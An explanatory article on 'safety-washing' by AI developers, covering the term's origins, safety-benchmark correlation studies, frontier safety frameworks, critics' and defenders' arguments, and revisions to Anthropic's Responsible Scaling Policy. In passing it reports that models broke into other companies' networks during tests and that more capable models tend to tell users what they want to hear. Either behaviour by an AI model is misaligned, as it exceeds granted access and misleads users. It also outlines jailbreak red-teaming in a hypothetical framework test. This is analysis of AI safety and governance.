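# Safety-Washing: AI Developers' Safety Commitments as Cover and as Grounds for Excluding Rivals

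## What safety commitments are and what "safety-washing" means

Safety-washing means giving the public a misleadingly good impression of how safe an AI developer's products or conduct are. The term is modeled on "greenwashing," in which a company presents itself as better for the environment than it is. Most of the debate about safety-washing concerns safety commitments, which are developers' public statements about what they will or will not do to prevent harm, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities or withholding it if the tests go badly. A few laws now require such statements, but developers made most of them voluntarily. Critics regard many of them as advertising. Others consider them the best available sign of which developers are careful, and some of these people want governments and customers to exclude those that aren't.

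### Where the word comes from

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, gave the word its sense through a comparison with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. By Scholl's account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions of dollars on television advertisements that present it as evidence of good stewardship. Scholl cautioned that the spending claim seems to come from a book with little sympathy for Chevron and might mislead, though the preserve and the advertisements do exist. If the story is right, everything in the advertisements could be true and viewers could still draw the wrong conclusion about the rest of the company.

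Scholl thought greenwashing was sometimes useful and sometimes sincere. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up surely care, but Scholl suspected that hotels would care less if water and power cost less. Scholl expected the same pattern to grow in AI as more money went into alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One new company planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence." Scholl, who knew the company only from its website, guessed that the project would do more harm than good.

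The post made the word popular on the forum, but a commenter remembered often hearing it in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) defines the term more fully, as misleading people into believing that a product or practice is safe, or that a company gives safety high priority, when that isn't so. Vaintrob's examples include choosing whichever approach to safety suits the company, building a safety team and showing it off to journalists while giving it little power, and talking about "safety" when the company means some other quality the public wants, such as unbiased answers. The damage goes beyond the people who believe the claim, because a company that earns public approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work the label describes.

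A commenter on Vaintrob's post distinguished safety-washing from greenwashing, arguing that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so an outsider can rarely show that a company is doing it wrong. Vaintrob partly disagreed, doubting that people know the right approach to climate or humane farming as well as the comment implied. Still, AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to tons of emissions.

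The same commenter feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy, and works instead on preventing weapons from misfiring or software from misdiagnosing patients, is making AI safer in an ordinary sense but could still face the accusation. Vaintrob conceded the danger but wanted to distinguish the case of a developer that knows the public worries about several things, finds one of them easier to fix, and lets people believe that fixing it addresses them all.

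### The benchmark version

In 2024 the word acquired a narrower, technical use. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models on safety, measure anything apart from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests into one capability score per model, then checked whether the safety tests ranked the models in the same order. On ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, the rank correlation with capability was 82%, where 100% would mean an identical order. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, it was 81%. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer can raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. More capable models tended to be slightly less resistant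 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and were more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

Ren and colleagues attribute the practice to public relations, researchers seeking safety grants, and a custom of counting whatever a safety team produces as safety research. Their result still leaves some value in safety tests that correlate with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, that is a real gain, and the objection is to claiming special credit for it.

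For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same safety label often rank models in quite different orders. Agreement among bias tests was often close to zero. Accuracy on one of them, BBQ, is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, yet it agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement as proof that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Of 18 models, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B did best on a test of whether a model carries out harmful tasks and worst at recognizing harmless activity as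 harmless. Their study also qualifies the 2024 finding, because the link to general knowledge depended on the scoring formula. On a single test, one score rose steeply with knowledge and another hardly changed. These results support the commenter's point about measurement, and buyers still have no agreed way to tell which model is safest.

### What a safety framework contains

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have put their most detailed commitments into documents called safety frameworks. In these, the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and states what it will do when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these frameworks by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists their usual contents as tests for severe risks, information security, deployment safeguards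 and some arrangement for accountability.

For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that gives substantial help toward making a biological weapon unless its safeguards hold.

Applying the rule first requires a capability test. The developer recruits forty people with no laboratory training and asks each to write a plan for producing a virus. Twenty have only the internet, while the other twenty also have the model, with its refusals switched off so that the test shows what it can do. Biologists grade the plans without knowing who wrote which.

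Under the framework, the model crosses the threshold if the people who used it produce at least twice as many workable plans as the others. Four of the twenty succeed without the model and eleven succeed with it, which is more than double, so the model has crossed the threshold.

That result triggers the safeguards. The developer adds a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. It also tightens security around the model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter. It then gives outside evaluators two weeks to try to get a workable plan past the filter.

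If the evaluators get past the filter, the model stays inside the company while engineers repair the filter, and the evaluators try again. If they fail, a named executive approves the release, the board receives the results, and the developer describes the tests in a system card, the report it publishes with a model.

Even this fairly strict rule leaves the developer a lot of room. The developer itself chose to define "substantial" as a doubling. It could test an early version of the model, or spend an afternoon instead of a month trying to get the model's best performance. Because the rule covers only release, the developer's own staff can use the model while the filter still leaks.

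Frameworks are one of several kinds of commitment that have piled up since 2023. In date order:

- In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as attacking their own models to find flaws and protecting model weights, and as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, nine more companies had signed by July 2024.
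- In September 2023 companies began to publish safety frameworks of their own accord, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the earliest.
- In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and METR later counted four more signatories and twelve published documents.
- In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.
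- In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), a pledge of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements.

### Three charges under one word

Someone who accuses a developer of safety-washing may mean that it said something false, broke a promise, or said something true but misleading. Evidence that would prove one of these charges often does not support the others.

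The simplest case to describe is a false statement. Suppose the invented developer reports in its system card that six people succeeded with the model's help, when the real number was eleven. To prove such a statement false, a critic needs a claim specific enough to be true or false and a record showing that it was untrue when the developer made it. "Outside evaluators tested this model for two weeks" is much easier to disprove than "Safety is our highest priority." But the developer holds most of the records. Outsiders can test the released model, but the developer may have tested a different version, so the best evidence tends to be test logs, internal messages and testimony from people who were in the room. The internal messages also matter if the critic wants to call the statement a lie, since a wrong number can be an honest mistake.

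To prove that a developer broke a promise, a critic needs the promise's exact wording, proof that the situation it covers arose, and proof that the developer did not take the promised action. Adherence is a separate question from whether the promise was any good. In the invented case, the critic would have to show that the model crossed the threshold and that the developer released it before the outside evaluators had finished.

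Whether a developer has kept a commitment depends on the wording in force on the day it acted, and that wording can change often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. If a developer loosens a rule on Monday and on Tuesday releases a model that meets the looser rule, it has kept the rule. A critic may still have a good complaint about the change, or about an earlier assurance that the rule would last.

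The White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a company that skipped the tests on a weaker model did not break them. When Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on those commitments, they used only what the companies had published themselves and gave a zero wherever they found too little documentation. They noted that a company might have done the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to disclose, for example, how it catches insiders who try to steal its weights. A zero on such a scorecard is a reason to ask the company for evidence, but it does not establish a breach.

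The charge closest to the butterfly preserve example is deflection, in which a commitment about one harm draws the attention of the public, regulators or the company's own staff away from a different harm. Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its virus test honestly, follows its rule exactly and advertises itself as the safe choice, while its chatbot gives teenagers dangerous medical advice. It has said nothing false and broken no promise, but its safety claims may draw attention away from the medical advice.

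Here the critic has to show what the audience came to believe and identify a fact the developer left out that would have changed their minds. Surveys can help with the first. Vaintrob cites one about animal products, in which packaging claims about welfare and "natural" production made over half of consumers more interested in buying. This shows that the claims influence shoppers, but showing that they mislead takes separate evidence of how the farms treat the animals. For an AI developer, the missing fact might be that its much-publicized safety team has little say over releases, or that its framework covers only a small share of the harm.

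A safety commitment can mislead even when the developer keeps it. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that signing a pledge can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. For example, a company that was already paying outsiders to attack its models before July 2023 could meet that part of its White House commitments without doing anything new. Comparing a company's practices before and after it signed can provide evidence for this version of the charge, and Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports that would make the comparison possible.

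Misdirection is also the charge most open to abuse, because it depends on what the audience had in mind. If a developer works on reducing biased answers and calls that safety work, a listener who takes "safety" to mean human survival may be misled, while another may hear an accurate description. Vaintrob's commenter raised this worry. To make the accusation fairly, a critic has to name the harm people had in mind and show that the developer's words would lead them to believe it had been working on that harm.

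## The case that commitments serve as cover

Several critics think safety-washing is the usual result of the present arrangement, even among developers that keep their commitments, because each developer controls every point at which someone might discover that its models are unsafe. The developer picks the risks, sets the limits, runs the tests, grades the results, and presents the grade to customers, recruits, investors and legislators.

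The people who make this complaint agree on little else. Some write on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and fear that AI could end human life. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, regard that fear as speculation. Rumman Chowdhury ran an AI ethics team at Twitter that was eliminated after Elon Musk bought the company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks changes to developers' safety policies and looks for violations.

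### From choosing the risks to advertising the result

A safety framework covers only the risks its author lists. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made this objection to Anthropic's policy in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf said that, from the first version, the company had focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had made a similar criticism of the first international AI safety summit, in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Dobbe thought talk of superintelligence drew attention away from documented harms, and that the companies' in-house methods gave only a "safety veneer." Those methods are meant to improve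 a model's output, while Dobbe thinks the danger lies in how people and other systems use it.

The developer also sets the thresholds, and so decides how much risk other people should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers have no special right to make that decision. They take nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found formal risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating a risk, and that people who answer to the public then decide how much of it to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in routine life. Engineers can turn such a limit into a reliability target for each piece of equipment. On one common scale, a safety system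 at the top level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the bottom level at most once in ten.

Khlaaf and Myers West found nothing comparable in AI frameworks. Developers wrote of models that would not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how many deaths make a catastrophe or how unlikely one has to be. They also accuse developers of borrowing engineers' vocabulary. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers set the limit first, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. By Khlaaf and Myers West's reading, Google DeepMind reversed this order in its framework and used the safety case to set the limit. A military buyer who recognizes the term may assume that the developer has done the work a safety case normally requires.

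In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West treated the idea that models might do harm on their own as speculation, and that part of their argument has aged badly. By September 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Khlaaf was responding to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Those incidents make the dangers that the frameworks address look much more real, but they don't weaken the point about who decides. Khlaaf used them to ask whether such companies should be designing guardrails at all, and called it a conflict of interest for a company to report the risks of its own products.

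Testing gives the developer more room to decide what counts as safe. In a 2026 Hindustan Times interview, *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Chowdhury said that nobody has a rigorous way to test generative models, so the companies "get to construct what safety means." Somebody chooses the questions and answers in a benchmark, and Chowdhury described red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, as "a bunch of people in a room hacking at a model." Companies test for the harms they want to find, and Chowdhury said that critics also dig until they get the result they were looking for.

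Dobbe compares AI companies to the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold certified peanuts. When samples tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive had staff retest until they got a negative result, and nine people died. Dobbe wouldn't be surprised if AI companies did the same, but gives no example of one that has.

Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project gives the fullest account of this part of the argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher argues that companies write their own rules and then judge their own performance against them, with predictable results even if nobody involved is negligent. Gallagher's best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky said that the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because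 admitting a dangerous capability could have required a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, so the testimony is good evidence that self-grading tempts a company but not that Anthropic gave in.

Gallagher thinks an outside auditor would solve only part of the problem. If a company's rules demand little, an honest auditor will report that the company passed.

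Once a company has a grade, it can cite it when questioned. When the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, sent questions to technology companies, Amazon's reply cited an accredited certificate for managing AI risk, the voluntary commitments it had made alongside other companies, and its own testing of its models. The reply may be entirely accurate, but it shows how a company can use a pledge and a certificate to answer a watchdog. *Beware safety-washing* argues that people who want to do good may work for a harmful company, or invest in it, because they believe what it says about safety.

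Legislators are another audience for these commitments. Gallagher points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frameworks but let the companies decide what goes in them and do the checking. Gallagher allows that there was a reasonable case for this, since the companies understood their systems best and lawmakers probably couldn't have passed anything that ignored the industry's approach.

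Some developers now propose legislation themselves. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a law for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The proposal defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to significant death, injury or damage. A critic could say that this writes Anthropic's choice of risks into law. But the proposal, as described in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also includes independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous deployments. The lack of independent checking is one of Gallagher's main complaints. A company that wanted its commitments only as cover would have little reason to ask for either measure, unless it expected legislators to refuse.

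### Why critics expect the promises to give way

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (Hermle and Leicht, 2024) argues that a company's funders would not let it write strict rules for itself and grade itself harshly.

A company needs enormous amounts of computing to stay at the frontier. Large technology companies provide most of the money for it, and big investors provide some, and both have to justify what they spend. If Microsoft had serious reason to think that a developer might withhold a model on altruistic grounds after Microsoft had spent billions on it, paying for that model would be imprudent and might even breach Microsoft's duty to its shareholders. Microsoft would do better to fund a less scrupulous developer or build the model itself. So even a developer that makes its promises sincerely has to act as if it didn't mean them, or lose the funding and computing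 it needs to compete. Hermle and Leicht point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within hours, Microsoft came close to taking most of OpenAI's staff and computing, and Altman got the job back.

Hermle and Leicht exempted much technical safety research from their criticism, because customers want reliable products and the research pays for itself. Profit and safety conflict, in their view, when a commitment would make a company fall behind in a race. Outsiders can't force a company to follow a framework that it wrote for itself, and they doubted that public embarrassment would make it comply. Meta had published no framework at the time and seemed to suffer no harm. Hermle and Leicht also opposed writing these frameworks into law, because legislators would then start from the companies' own outline.

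Later events fit the prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July the largest developers had weakened key commitments even as their models grew more powerful. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, reaches the milder conclusion that the corporate structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

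The theory is hard to test, though. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it capped their profits, and into Anthropic although its charter commits it to a public benefit. If funders tolerated only the pursuit of maximum profit, they should have stayed away. Hermle and Leicht answer that such structures survive because they haven't yet interfered with profit, but that would explain any surviving commitment. A fair test requires a commitment that a developer kept even though it cost a good deal of money.

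### An economic model of selective disclosure

Economists have modeled how a company can mislead people while saying only true things. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad, to create too favorable an image. One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, which promoted an advanced wastewater system that it had installed on 3 of its 26 cruise ships. Another is a voluntary US program for reporting greenhouse gases, which let a utility report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, the electric utilities that took part reported reductions while their emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out cut theirs.

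In the model, a company has two activities. Each either succeeds, with probability r, and adds u to the company's value, or fails and adds a smaller amount d. Investors know r. Before reporting, the manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ, and investors can't see whether the manager knows it. The manager wants the highest possible share price and may withhold anything, but can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever the manager discloses. Investors read the report and price the company at its expected value, taking into account how managers behave.

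An activist investigates any company that reports one success and says nothing about the other activity. With probability α, the activist proves that the manager was hiding a failure and imposes a cost P, for instance through a boycott. Companies that admit a failure or report nothing are not punished.

A manager who knows only of successes will report them, and one who knows only of failures will say nothing. The choice is difficult for a manager who knows of one success and one failure.

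Suppose a success is worth $10 million and a failure nothing, and that r and θ are both one half. Out of sixteen such companies, on average four know of one success and don't know how the other activity went. Two know of one success and one failure. If those two hide their failures, investors see six companies that each report one success, and they can't tell which are hiding a failure. The four are worth $15 million each, counting the unknown activity at $5 million, and the two are worth $10 million each. Investors therefore price each of the six at the average, about $13.3 million.

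A manager with a mixed record therefore gains about $3.3 million by hiding the failure. If the activist has a one-in-five chance of catching the company and the penalty is $10 million, the expected penalty is $2 million, so hiding the failure is still profitable. If the chance rises to three in five, the expected penalty is $6 million. Investors would then expect companies to admit failures, and would pay $15 million for one that reports a lone success. After the expected penalty, hiding the failure would yield $9 million, less than the $10 million the manager would get by admitting it.

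The table repeats the calculation for companies with worse and better prospects, with θ still at one half. The figures, in millions of dollars, show what a manager with one success and one failure can expect from each kind of report when investors correctly anticipate the manager's choice.

| Chance that an activity goes well | Expected penalty for hiding | Report both | Report only the success | Report nothing | Best choice |
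|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 | Both |
| 10% | 6 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | Both |
| 50% | 2 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 6.7 | Only the success |
| 50% | 6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | Both |
| 80% | 2 | 10.0 | 14.7 | 13.3 | Only the success |
| 80% | 6 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.7 | Nothing |

Investors already expect the 10% company to fail, so hiding a failure gains it too little to justify the risk. A company with an excellent reputation loses little by staying silent. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that companies with a moderate chance of a good record are the most likely to disclose selectively. The same rise in the penalty makes the 50% company honest and the 80% company silent, so a campaign against greenwash can deprive the public of some true information.

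As the probability that the manager knows the company's record (θ) approaches one, investors assume that a silent manager is hiding something, and managers with mixed records move toward full disclosure. Better internal monitoring therefore makes companies more open, but in the model a company has no incentive to install it, because a manager who finds a failure would rather be able to plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell take this as a reason for governments to encourage monitoring.

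Lyon and Maxwell wrote about the environment but thought their analysis applied equally to social issues. If it also applies to AI, accusations of safety-washing can push a well-regarded developer to publish less, and a developer gains nothing by searching hard for a harm it would then have to explain. The model is more favorable to companies than the critics are. It assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success and that outsiders can check every statement, whereas an AI developer often decides for itself what counts as passing and holds most of the records. According to *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of environmental ratings, companies that pay for better disclosure get no reward for it when investors can't tell good disclosure from good performance. Lyon and Maxwell also left out a company's choice of projects, so their model doesn't cover a developer that works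 on whichever risks are easiest to fix.

### Whether sincerity matters

Some critics think developers don't mean what they promise. When Anthropic removed its pause pledge, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing and was showing that it was "open for business." In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, Khlaaf calls the company's filter for nuclear questions security theater, arguing that a model whose training data held no nuclear secrets has none to reveal.

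In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025), a management professor at Cambridge, makes a similar charge against the public-benefit corporation, the legal form that several developers have chosen. He calls it a "wildly successful form of ethics-washing." Delaware law requires such a company to report every two years on the good it has done, but doesn't require it to publish the report or let anyone independent assess it.

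*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight while lobbying to weaken the RAISE Act and SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Among other things, Anthropic opposed allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred. Such lobbying is consistent with bad faith, but a company may also sincerely think a particular provision is a mistake.

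Others think good faith makes little difference. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, also on the forum, describes how developers can use real alignment work to look safety-conscious and avoid stricter mandates. If that is right, better research also makes their publicity more effective. Hermle and Leicht say a company's policy team can serve its profits without anyone on the team having bad intentions. Chowdhury similarly said, from experience, that a safety team in a policy or research department mainly faces the outside world and has to wait for an invitation to discuss the product, however much its members care.

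Khlaaf has also made this second argument. In 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with the US Department of War, much of the discussion concerned the companies' "red lines," the uses they would refuse. Khlaaf said that this was "papering over" the real problem, which is that generative AI is too inaccurate for choosing military targets. Companies could keep to all their red lines without solving this problem.

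The disagreement affects what critics ask for. Exposing developers might be enough if they are insincere, but if sincere promises do the same damage, someone outside the company has to set the rules. Chowdhury wants laws, and accepts that governments would enforce them badly for five to eight years. Gallagher would copy financial accounting, where a private board writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator and no company writes the rules for its own audit. Dobbe opposes certifying frontier models at all, because certificates would help companies keep their products secret. Dobbe would rather apply the safety engineering that nuclear plants and aviation already use.

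The Midas Project is less hostile to pledges than its findings might suggest. Its director, Tyler Johnston, called companies' Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, and asked the signatories to follow through. He found both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped," and published grades so that people could see which companies were behind. Hermle and Leicht, by contrast, want people to give these documents much less attention.

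## The case that commitments constrain developers

Defenders of safety commitments think a company behaves differently once it has published a rule. Employees can cite the rule when a colleague wants to skip a safeguard, and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Legislators can copy it, and rivals come under pressure to match it. The argument assumes that executives want to avoid embarrassment, but not that they are selfless.

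Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether commitments constrain developers, because the company has published its successive versions and Holden Karnofsky has described at length how the policy worked inside the company. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting that produced version 3.0 in February 2026. He has a stake in the policy, but his account is fairly candid, since it lists failures as well as successes.

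### What a written rule does inside a company

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives such policies three purposes: to push companies to develop safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about which dangers are real. The first relies on companies' concern for their reputations. If a company has said that a certain kind of model isn't safe to train without a certain safeguard, it will look bad if it has the model but not the safeguard.

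His main example is the filter Anthropic built to block questions about chemical and biological weapons. The policy required strong protection for any model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such weapons, as part of a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Researchers had to invent the filter, and engineers had to run it inside the company's products without making them slow or expensive. Other employees had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies offering the model ran the same filter. These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous.

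Karnofsky thinks a project to make a model resistant to jailbreaks normally ends with some teams doing their part and others not, which leaves the model easy to jailbreak. At Anthropic, everyone knew that the leadership had publicly declared the goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might undermine it. Karnofsky believes the company reached a level of protection that it wouldn't have reached without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

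Publication also helped constrain Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released a report explaining why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when employees have discussed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The company can still make the change, but whoever proposes it needs a reason that will look respectable in public.

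The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how quickly data could leave its systems, to make model weights harder to steal. But employees disagreed about what the standard required, and some thought it required protection even against a skilled engineer with authorized access. Karnofsky thinks that was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably met the weaker reading without the new limits. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from duller security work, which would be a mild case of deflection inside the company.

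All of this is one insider's account, and Anthropic can't be compared with an otherwise identical company that has no policy. Still, his claim about the filter is much more specific than the usual assurance that a company takes safety seriously, and his colleagues could contradict it if it were false.

A written rule also lets employees report violations. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it is supposed to hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

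### Rivals and legislators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top," in which companies compete to be more responsible. To encourage this, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, as many do, to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about how much the practice matters to recruits.

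The record partly fits this story. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built their own filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, count eleven other companies with frameworks. But governments were also pressing for frameworks, notably at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example can't account for all of them.

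California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success. Karnofsky argues that officials more readily require what companies already do because they care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible. But in February 2026 he said lawmakers hadn't come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. Hermle and Leicht, who didn't want legislators to start from the companies' own outline, could cite the same history to support their position.

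### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company wrote that if a model in training reached the level that required ASL-3 security before that security was ready, "we will pause training until" it was. If stopgap measures failed on a finished model, it would withdraw the model or even delete its weights, though it thought this unlikely.

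An exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own share of the added risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument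 that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk and it hasn't matched them. Neither promise would apply in the case that worries people most, a close race where one competitor is careless.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only with a clear lead, or when every rival at that level has contained the risk |
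| A rival skips equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, and must acknowledge the risk | No duty to delay without a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | A requirement at the top threshold for AI research ability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | A requirement | A promise to maintain or improve them |
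| Public account of risk | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 but had never finished defining the level above them. Version 3.0 therefore withdrew a promise about future safeguards without removing any already in place. Williams and Freund describe a shift from starting with a high level of safeguards, which the company might lower if rivals were lax, to starting with a lower level that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

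### Why Anthropic dropped it

Karnofsky's complaint about the pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent is easier to understand given what the next thresholds would have required. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. People at the company understood that it would then have to protect its weights from government-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the strictest level of security "currently not possible." An employee who concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would in effect have been ordering the company to stop its main business.

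The tests weren't clear enough to counter that pressure. Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

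The new policy also contains a fuller version of Jared Kaplan's argument against unilateral commitments. If one developer paused and the rest didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

Karnofsky doubted that a pause by one company alone would work as an alarm. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high, so he expected most people to see a pause as "crying wolf." He also thought that some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He believed no frontier company would slow down much because of such a policy, and he saw little downside to saying so openly.

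This comes close to conceding the critics' point that the promise was empty. Karnofsky argues that smaller promises work better because people try hardest for goals they might reach. He compares this to a five-kilometer run, in which aiming for a personal record produces a better time than aiming for the world record. So version 3.0 replaced the threat of a pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic will report its progress. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble.

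### What critics made of the change

In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another thought people had relied on that promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. A third commenter was astonished that so few people mentioned money, since Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public.

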